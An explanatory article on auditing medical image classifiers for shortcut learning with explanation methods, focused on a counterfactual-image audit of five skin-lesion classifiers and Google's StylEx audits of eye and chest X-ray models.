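# Using explanations to find faults in medical AI classifiers before multi-site validation, and what they can and cannot do for clinical decisions

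## Background: medical classifiers, shortcuts and the two uses of explanations

A medical image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to a category, such as benign or malignant for a photograph of a mole, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia. Explanation methods try to find the reason indirectly, for example by marking the part of the image that most influenced the output. Developers can use these explanations to look for faults before they pay for tests at several hospitals. Manufacturers also display them beside the prediction to the doctor deciding about a patient. People often confuse these two uses, which need separate evidence because an explanation that helps a developer may not help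 a doctor.

### Training and scoring a classifier

Training a medical image classifier requires images with known diagnoses. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) followed a fairly standard procedure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. Their labels came from software that scanned radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. They put 70% of the patients in a training group and 10% in a tuning group, and held back 20% for the final test. They started with a network already trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and had the network produce a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine diagnoses.

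A loss function measures how far each score is from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which adds −log p to the loss when a patient with pneumonia gets a score of p. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The training algorithm then shifts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Zech and colleagues stopped training after three passes without improvement on the tuning images. Nothing in this process defines pneumonia, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss.

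The result is a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the value at which a score starts to count as positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a worked example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. (ADNEX uses measurements that a clinician enters, not raw pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.) With a threshold of 10%, the counts for 894 women were:

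| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Probability below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Raising the threshold generally increases specificity but lowers sensitivity, and choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%.

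A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how many flagged patients have the disease. In this group, 414 of the 578 flagged women (72%) had cancer. But half of all the women in the group had cancer. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant, the share of flagged patients with cancer would drop to about 23%.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not depend on a single threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked the malignant tumour higher in about 91% of the 199,640 possible pairs. Because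 the AUC depends only on ranking, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. A model can therefore have a good AUC and still give wrong probabilities. ADNEX's probabilities were too low overall, as the group had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

### Shortcuts, and why the usual test misses them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the disease, and so may fail elsewhere. The standard example involves pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, and many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain already in place. A classifier can score well on these images by detecting drains, but it will then do badly on untreated patients, the ones a doctor would want it for. Newer models can have the same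 problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines it in a model that links medical images with text.

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, and the labels don't specify which feature the developers intended. A network may therefore rely on a chest drain even when the collapsed lung is also in the image, because the drain is a crisp line and the edge of the lung can be very faint.

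The final test usually doesn't expose this, even though the network has never seen the test images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions. In the original pictures, shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer, so no score on pictures of that kind could show which of them the network was using. The same problem occurs with hospital data, because a random split copies every coincidence in the training images, drains included, into the test images.

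Zech and colleagues found this problem on a larger scale. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Their classifier reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 at a third site, Indiana University. A network trained to identify the source hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, so the images contained information about the hospital that a classifier could use. When the team resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between internal and external results disappeared. It returned when they made the prevalence differ tenfold. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), but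 the resampling experiment makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

A classifier can score well in internal tests even when there is no valid rule to find. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* describes models that "predicted" from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether a patient abstained from beer or refried beans. The researchers traced this accuracy to factors such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site.

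Data from the same source can still expose a shortcut if someone already suspects it. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and on the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. But this check only works if researchers know which shortcuts to suspect, and most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them, as Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues found in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*.

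### The usual order of testing

The internal test comes first and uses held-out images from the source that supplied the training data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) reject the term "independent", which developers often use for this test set, because the training and test images come from one dataset.

Researchers then carry out external validation, testing the finished classifier on data from a source not used in its development, typically another hospital or a later period. This can reveal a shortcut that fails at the new site. However, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns, based on COVID-19 classifiers, that external validation may miss a shortcut that also works there.

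Multi-site validation repeats the external test at several hospitals or clinics, usually with different patients and equipment. Unlike a single outside test, it shows how much performance varies between sites. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. A test at one outside hospital could have given a result almost anywhere in that range, making the model look much better or worse than its average.

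Testing at many sites is slow and expensive, which is a practical reason to look for faults first. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers. They suggest that such an audit could make debugging easier before developers pay for multi-site testing.

The last stage is study in clinical use. It often begins with a silent trial, in which the classifier runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. In *The silent trial*, the AUC of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 at this stage. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted since development. After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. A silent trial cannot show benefit, since nobody acts on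 the output. Showing benefit requires an interventional study, which tests whether giving clinicians the output changes what they do or how patients fare (*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*).

### The main kinds of explanation

Saliency maps are the most common kind of explanation in radiology. A saliency map is a heatmap over the image that marks the parts with the most influence on the output. In the basic version, which *RoentMod* describes, software calculates for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel changed, and colours the pixel accordingly. The map shows only location, so it cannot single out a feature that covers the whole image, such as a pink tint across a photograph. It can also mark the right location when the classifier is using the wrong feature there, as *Mask of Truth* demonstrated with photographs of the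 back of the eye.

Concept scores start from a feature a doctor would recognise, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule. In the best-known method, TCAV, researchers collect images that show the concept and images that don't, and record the network's internal activity for both. They fit a straight boundary between the two groups, and the direction across it towards the concept images represents "spikier". The score is the fraction of cases in which shifting the network's activity slightly in that direction raises the output for a class such as malignancy. TCAV can only test concepts that researchers have collected images for, although newer variants search for candidate concepts automatically.

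An explanation can also consist of similar past cases. Some software retrieves earlier images that resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses. In other systems, the network works by comparing parts of the image with stored typical examples. Doctors find this kind of explanation familiar, but its value depends on whether the stored cases resemble their patients.

A counterfactual image is a real image altered to change the classifier's output while staying close to the original. For example, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, researchers made photographs of healthy retinas look diseased by adding lesions, while the blood vessels and optic disc stayed recognisably those of the same patient. Comparing the original with the altered image shows which changes go with a different output. Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual can show changes in colour and texture.

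Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations are the easiest kind to read but probably the hardest to check. In tests on mammograms, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the models' answers, stated confidence and written explanations were largely disconnected from the evidence in the image.

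Many systems also show a confidence score, which indicates how likely the output is to be right but gives no reason for it. Some papers, including *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), still count the score as an explanation.

An explanation from any of these methods can be plausible without being faithful. A plausible explanation fits what a doctor would expect, and a faithful one reflects what the classifier computed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively scrambled a network's learned weights and found that several popular saliency methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps followed edges and textures in the image, regardless of what the network had learned. A radiologist could not have told this from looking at one of them. Of 179 radiology studies up to early 2021 that used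 explanations, only one formally measured their quality.

### A developer's question and a clinician's question

A developer wants to know what a classifier relies on in general. They can spend weeks going through thousands of images, discard explanations that turn out badly, and test a suspicion directly by changing the tint of every image and recording what happens to the output. Explanations that reveal faults are useful to the developer. If the heatmaps repeatedly highlight chest drains, for example, the developer has found something to fix.

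A clinician has a few minutes to decide whether to follow a classifier's advice about one patient. The clinician may see plain advice, which is the prediction with or without a confidence score, or explained advice, which adds an explanation to the same prediction. Knowing that the classifier generally responds to dark pigment does not tell the clinician whether it is right about this patient's mole.

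Developers sometimes misjudge what clinicians want from an explanation. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a team building a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants assumed that clinicians wanted to know how the model worked internally. The clinicians wanted to know which parts of the video had raised the risk estimate, so that they could rewatch them and judge for themselves. Clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) also valued explanations of single cases, and said these raised their trust, particularly when the highlighted features matched their clinical knowledge. But an explanation can seem plausible even when the prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore need to test, in experiments with clinicians, whether explained advice leads to better decisions than advice alone, including in cases where the classifier is wrong.

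## An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, step by step

The proposal to audit a medical classifier before multi-site validation comes from one sentence in the discussion of *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave and colleagues, computer scientists and dermatologists at the University of Washington and Stanford, posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the journal version in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that December. Their audit identified the attributes that five skin-lesion classifiers respond to. To their knowledge, nobody had done this thoroughly, in medical terms, for any classifier of medical images. They didn't repair any classifier or check whether their findings predicted failures at particular hospitals.

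The team first tried saliency maps. Three popular methods showed little more than that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and their results weren't always consistent even on that. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Su-In Lee, one of the senior authors, explains that a map of locations can't distinguish the attributes that matter in dermatology, because they can overlap and appear as textures and tones. The team then turned to counterfactual images.

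### The classifiers and the images

All five classifiers estimate from a picture whether a skin lesion is malignant. Four predict melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, and the fifth, DeepDerm, predicts malignancy in general.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical |
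| Scanoma | Commercial smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

Dermoscopic images come from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that makes deeper layers of the skin visible. Clinical images are ordinary photographs.

The team extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files and rebuilt them in the software the audit needed. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of an image, or 720 calculations per prediction, so the team trained a version with three networks. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. The developers of some other prominent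 classifiers declined to share them. A company auditing its own product would not face these difficulties.

The audit used two public image collections. The team kept only melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them, such as moles and wart-like seborrheic keratoses. This left 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k. ISIC has the more reliable diagnoses, most of them from laboratory examination of the tissue, but it shows mainly light skin. Fitzpatrick17k has a wider range of skin tones and noisier labels.

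The audit used a third collection, DDI, only to test performance. It contains 282 clinical images from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy-proven diagnoses, and was the only one of the three known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it. DDI includes many patients with dark skin and some with rare conditions, and its cases are probably harder than average because doctors tend to biopsy lesions they are unsure about. Any of these could explain the poor results, but the scores don't show which. The team couldn't use counterfactual images to investigate, because DDI was too small to train the image generator.

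### How the generator makes a counterfactual image

The team modified a method that Singla, Pollack and colleagues introduced in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019). Singla and colleagues compare it to a "tuning knob" with which the user turns a classifier's output up or down to see how the image has to change. The method requires access to the classifier's output and gradient (the change in output for a small change in each pixel), but not to its inner layers.

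The work is done by a second neural network, the generator, which takes a real image x and a target c and produces an altered image G(x, c). The target is one of ten bins. Bin 0 covers classifier outputs from 0 to 0.1, bin 1 covers 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to bin 9. The generator aims for the centre of the bin, c/10 + 0.05, so bin 0 calls for an output of 0.05 and bin 9 for 0.95. There are three requirements:

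- The altered image should look like a real image from the same collection.
- The classifier's output for the altered image should be close to the target.
- The original should be recoverable. If the generator receives the altered image along with the original's own bin, it should return something close to the original.

Each requirement has its own loss term. For realism, a third network called the discriminator, D, gives every image a score. Training pushes the scores of real images above 1 and those of generated images below −1 by minimising

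max(0, 1 − D(real image)) + max(0, 1 + D(generated image)).

The generator's realism loss is −D(G(x, c)), which falls as the generated images become harder to tell from real ones. Because the two networks train against each other, engineers call the pair a generative adversarial network.

The target loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a target p and an actual output q it equals

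p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With a target of 0.95, an image that the classifier scores at 0.10 has a loss of about 2.0. The loss falls to about 0.5 at a score of 0.50 and to 0.02 at 0.90. Training therefore pushes the generator strongly to get the image across the decision threshold, but only weakly to move the score closer to the target after that.

The reconstruction loss adds up pixel differences. If b is the original image's own bin, the loss is

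|x − G(x, b)| + |x − G(G(x, c), b)|.

The first part penalises any change to an image when the target output is the same as the image's current output. The second part penalises any difference between the original image and the version produced by changing it to match the target and then changing it back.

The generator minimises the average of realism loss + target loss + 3 × reconstruction loss. DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by eye. Singla and colleagues had used 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it in steps until the alterations became visible while the lesion still looked like the same lesion. They kept the same settings for every classifier, which makes the classifiers easier to compare. A different weight would have made the alterations larger or smaller, and people would presumably have noticed somewhat different attributes.

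### Keeping irrelevant changes out

The most important modification is to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator also receives the target bin and learns to distinguish generated images from real images *in that bin*. Suppose that images with high malignancy scores often happen to include a ruler. The generator can then make its "malignant" images look more typical of that bin by adding rulers, even if rulers don't affect the classifier's output. An auditor comparing the images would wrongly conclude that they do.

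DeGrave and colleagues removed the target from the discriminator, so it compares generated images with real images of every kind. Adding a ruler now brings no particular gain in realism and increases the reconstruction loss. The only remaining reason to change something in an image is to move the classifier's output.

To test this, they trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it was unlikely to depend on dots. Then they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. When the generator made benign and malignant versions of images, it altered the dot with the original discriminator but not with the new one.

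This is good evidence that the modification removes one kind of false alarm, although it involves a single, very simple artefact. It doesn't show how often the audit would find a real fault, because testing that requires classifiers with known faults. Later work has begun to examine this. For example, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses positive controls, which are cases where a working method should find something. The new discriminator also doesn't guarantee that attributes change one at a time. It still scores whole images, so if two attributes nearly always occur together in real photographs, the discriminator may score a generated image with only one of them as fake.

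The team also replaced the generator's architecture, because the original tended to lose fine hairs and add faint lines that weren't in the photograph. Without this change, they could have learned hardly anything about hair, which turned out to matter for several classifiers.

Each classifier needed a separate generator for each of the two image collections, ten in all. The team used only the two extreme targets, bins 0 and 9, to make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original. In one example, Scanoma scored the original lesion 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had lighter pigment in the lesion and fewer brown dots on the surrounding skin. Dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs every image, the blur will be in both versions and nobody will mistake it for something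 the classifier responds to.

### From image pairs to a list of attributes

The team first checked that the classifier placed the two versions in each pair on opposite sides of its decision threshold. Two dermatologists then looked for visible artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets, and either of them could reject an image. An original stayed in the study only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This made the comparison fair, because every classifier was tested on the same lesions, but it also limited the audit to lesions that all the generators could alter cleanly. The final set had 92 originals from Fitzpatrick17k and 100 from ISIC.

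Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then annotated the pairs independently. The paper credits two of its authors, Cai and Daneshjou, with analysing the counterfactual images, so the readers were apparently members of the team, which makes the blinding important. The software placed the benign version on the left or right at random and shuffled pairs from all the classifiers together, so the dermatologists didn't know which version was which or which classifier a pair belonged to.

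For each pair of images, A and B, the dermatologists first chose the one that looked more likely to be a melanoma. They then listed every attribute that differed and marked it as only in A, more in A, more in B, only in B, or different in a way that can't be ranked. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a menu, merging "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" into one item. After that, the dermatologists could pick from the menu or keep typing. The final list for the ISIC images had 45 attributes, from the colour of the lesion to the blurriness of the photograph.

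Starting with free text was sensible, because a fixed checklist would probably have reflected what dermatologists look for in a mole and might have left out the tint of the photograph.

For each classifier, an attribute's score in a given direction is the share of all judgements, across both dermatologists and all images, that recorded the attribute as differing in that direction. An attribute counts as a malignant signal if its score in the malignant direction is more than twice its score in the benign direction, and as a benign signal if the reverse is true. Otherwise, the audit assigns it no direction.

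In an invented example, two dermatologists each judge the same 100 pairs of images, giving 200 judgements. They find more hair in the benign image in 80 judgements and more in the malignant image in 30. The scores are 0.40 and 0.15, so hair is a benign signal for this classifier. If they had found more hair in the malignant image in 50 judgements, the second score would be 0.25 and hair would have no direction.

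The factor of two keeps small differences from looking like findings, but it applies regardless of how many observations a ratio is based on. Six judgements against two would meet the threshold, and so would 60 against 20. The results for frequent attributes are therefore much more reliable than those for rare ones.

### What the classifiers respond to

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, in both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It nearly always went with a malignant output, and dermatologists also read it as a sign of malignancy. Several other attributes on the list are in dermatology textbooks, including irregular networks of pigment lines and the blue-white veil, a bluish area under a whitish film that is fairly specific to melanoma. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion and to the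 photograph's colours.

| Attribute | Direction | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant | All classifiers, except that ModelDerm reversed it on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | All classifiers |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant | Some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC |
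| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Several classifiers |
| Lines and texture of surrounding skin | Benign | Scanoma and ModelDerm, dermoscopic images |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers | Several classifiers |
| Pink tint | Differs between classifiers | Most classifiers, mainly dermoscopic images |
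| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | Clinical images, most clearly SIIM-ISIC |

The classifiers agreed much more about the lesion than about its surroundings. A pink tint went with a benign output from DeepDerm and a malignant one from Scanoma, so at least one of those associations must be misleading. The disagreement suggests that these classifiers learned chance patterns in their training data. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Daneshjou uses hair to show how that could happen. If many of the confirmed melanomas in a training set happened to be on hairy skin, a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma. She adds that exposing such a problem gives developers the chance to correct it. The audit didn't trace any of the associations to training data, so chance patterns remain only a plausible explanation.

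An attribute that textbooks don't mention isn't necessarily a shortcut. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), cites later research that found sun-damaged skin more often around melanomas than around benign moles. Hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is. An audit can show that a classifier responds to brown spots, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it should.

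The team also used the dermatologists' answers to the first question, about which image looked more like melanoma, to measure how well each classifier agreed with them. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything worse. The classifiers mostly agreed with the dermatologists, except for ModelDerm, which had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, a type its developers had never trained it on. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both collections, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with dermatologists is a poor guide to which classifier makes the fewest mistakes.

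The team also used counterfactual images to examine individual errors. Scanoma flagged one benign lesion that had dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. It flagged another benign lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent lines, which is much harder to defend. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual that ModelDerm classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair. A dermatologist wouldn't normally take a lighter lesion as a sign of melanoma. The team chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each type of error is.

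### Checking the tint directly

Everything in the table depends on a generator and on what two people noticed in its images. The team wanted a check that used neither. Colour suited this because a formula can change it without altering the rest of the image.

They converted all 20,260 ISIC images to CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from hue. Then they shifted every image's colour by the same amount, repeated this for hues all the way around the colour circle, and recorded the average change in each classifier's output. The shift was large enough to see but still plausible for a photograph, similar to the correction a digital camera makes for the colour of the light.

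The outputs changed in the same directions as they had with the counterfactual images. Pinker images had more benign outputs from DeepDerm and more malignant outputs from Scanoma. The largest average change across all classifiers and hues was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a drop of that size would change any result between 0.50 and 0.67 from malignant to benign. DeGrave reports in the dissertation that two other ways of shifting colour gave similar results.

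The tint experiment is the strongest evidence in the audit. It covers the whole collection and changes one thing at a time, and a camera setting or a different lamp could plausibly produce the same effect in a clinic. DeGrave and colleagues conclude from it that the attributes on their list influence the classifiers. That is right for tint, but applying it to the other attributes is an extrapolation from an unusual case, since tint affects the whole image evenly. The team says it had no reliable way to add or remove a pigment network without changing something else. StylEx, a generator designed to isolate single attributes, offers one way around this problem, and other auditors have used it.

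### Skin tone or lighting

Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference in the clinical images, and it consistently appeared with malignant outputs. This may be the most serious finding, because earlier research had shown that skin-lesion classifiers perform worse on dark skin. If darker skin alone raises the score, patients with dark skin could get more false alarms.

But the counterfactual images don't show whether the classifier responds to skin tone or to lighting. Sometimes the whole background was darker, which could represent either a darker complexion or an underexposed photograph. In other images, the darkening appeared only in shadowed areas or around the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion look larger. A generator learns to produce darker pixels, but its training doesn't distinguish between the possible physical causes.

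The team tried to separate them by directly changing the brightness of the clinical images, much as in the colour experiment. They used three methods: multiplying the raw light values, adding a constant to perceived lightness, and scaling lightness in a newer colour space. The conclusions varied considerably with the method, so the experiment did not settle the question.

Either explanation would be worrying. Camera makers have tended to tune exposure and colour for light skin, so a classifier sensitive to lighting could still treat patients with dark skin differently. The preprint presented the audit as uncovering a skin-tone bias. In the dissertation, DeGrave describes several ways such a bias *may* arise and calls for further studies to establish any link. This later, more careful wording fits the evidence better. A developer who got this result would know to test the classifier on patients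 with dark skin under controlled lighting, but wouldn't yet know what to fix.

### What the audit can miss

The results can include only differences that a person notices and can put into words. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find very difficult, so classifiers may well use patterns that no dermatologist would name. A specialist in dermoscopy might also concentrate on the classic signs of melanoma and overlook the background.

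According to DeGrave, the generator's design probably makes large changes of shape unlikely, including changes to the size of a lesion. The audit might therefore underestimate how much a classifier depends on size. Features that are rare in the collections, such as surgical stitches, would seldom appear in the altered images. The audit also scores each attribute separately, so it can't show, for example, that redness matters only when the lesion is dark.

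How often dermatologists note an attribute depends on the classifier, but also on how many images the attribute is relevant to, how easily the generator can alter it and how visible the alteration is. The frequencies therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of importance, since a barely perceptible change can have a large effect on the output. For example, the dermatologists noted pink tint most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most when the team altered the colours directly. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but differed on how often it appeared.

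DeGrave adds that the audit is "not directly applicable" to helping a physician decide about one patient.

### What such an audit costs

The paper doesn't give the total time the audit took, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The 192 originals and five classifiers make 960 pairs. The dermatologists annotated these in 48 sets of 20, at about half an hour per set, or about 24 hours per dermatologist. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. All ten therefore required between ten weeks and ten months of computing time, which ten cards running in parallel could complete in a month at most.

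By the same arithmetic, a developer with one classifier would need 192 pairs, two generators, and about five hours from each of two dermatologists. If the product accepts only one type of image, the developer would need about 100 pairs and one generator. The 889 clinical images were enough to train on, so an audit doesn't require a huge collection.

These figures underestimate the total effort. They leave out the programming, the work of sorting free-text descriptions into a menu, and the time the dermatologists spent screening images for artefacts. The screening must have been considerable work, since the 960 accepted pairs alone contain 1,920 images. Even so, a small team could do the audit in a few weeks or months, without new patients, hospital contracts or new data. DeGrave and colleagues give no figure for the cost of multi-site validation, so nobody can calculate the saving from their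 paper.

The colour experiment takes far less work than the rest of the audit. It needs only the classifier and a set of images, with no generator or dermatologist, so a developer could run it at the start. However, the team had a reason to test for a pink tint, because the dermatologists had repeatedly noted it in the image pairs.

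## Other audits of real classifiers

Researchers at Google use StylEx, an image generator whose settings ideally control one visible attribute each, to study attributes that are harder to isolate than tint. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023; published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024) applied it to eight prediction tasks. Other auditors work without a generator, looking for groups of patients on whom a classifier does badly or sorting its saliency maps into clusters. Nearly all of this work examined research models, not products.

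### StylEx: one attribute at a time

In an audit with StylEx, the team trains a classifier, trains a generator to suit it, searches for generator settings that change the classifier's output, and shows the results to a panel of experts.

The generator rebuilds each image from 5,952 numerical settings. Its training penalises images that look fake, differences between the rebuilt image and the original, and differences between the classifier's outputs for the two. The last penalty protects faint signs because losing them would change the classifier's output. A generator trained only for realism could smooth away a slight narrowing of the arteries and still produce a convincing retina.

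The team first discarded 2,048 settings that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. To find which of the rest affected the classifier's output, they took 1,000 images, half from each class, and moved one setting at a time up and down by four standard deviations. They kept a setting if it shifted the output in a consistent direction and by more than 0.15 in roughly 10% of the images in both classes, or in roughly 20% of those in one class. They adjusted these percentages for each classifier until about ten attributes remained, so the number kept doesn't show how many attributes a classifier uses.

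| Image | The classifier predicts | AUC | Attributes that raised the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflection from the retina |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Thicker eyeliner, fainter blood vessels |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina |
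| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Enlarged left ventricle, darker image |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones, lower collarbones |

Several of these attributes were already known, so they could be used to check the method. Doctors recognise one type of cataract by its spokes, smoking widens the retinal veins, and an enlarged left ventricle is a standard abnormality on a chest X-ray. StylEx found all three without instructions to look for them. This is reassuring, but these signs are strong and familiar, so finding them doesn't show that the method would find a subtle shortcut. The team had intended to use only classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, but four of the eight didn't meet that threshold.

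### Eyeliner, collarbones and the expert panel

The eyeliner result is the clearest case of a confounder, a factor linked to both the attribute and the condition. The confounder here is sex, since women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men and wear more make-up. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner setting also raised its estimated probability that the patient was female. A classifier like this could underestimate the risk of anaemia in someone without make-up.

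Higher collarbones in an X-ray lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones sit higher in portable X-rays, which staff usually take at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. In this dataset, 76% of the X-rays of White patients were portable, compared with 69% for Black patients, and the classifier may have picked up that difference in how the hospital took the images. The panel had expected the opposite effect, because Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates.

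Another odd result involved a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. Blood sugar also tends to rise with age, yet the classifier predicted a lower chance of poor blood-sugar control when the ring was thicker. The photographs came from a diabetic eye-screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than average. Finding this explanation required knowledge of the programme that was not in the images.

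This is the reason for the panel, which included clinicians, engineers and social scientists. In a Google post of the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the four categories into which findings fell:

- known associations;
- associations known in the clinical literature that could warrant further statistical examination;
- new associations that need investigation, such as the pale eyelid margin;
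- associations with a strong likelihood of confounding or other bias.

However, the panel discussed only the attributes that one expert had chosen beforehand for each type of image, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. That criterion is sensible for finding new signs of disease but poor for finding faults, since many shortcuts have no physiological explanation. Experts also couldn't describe some of the changes they saw.

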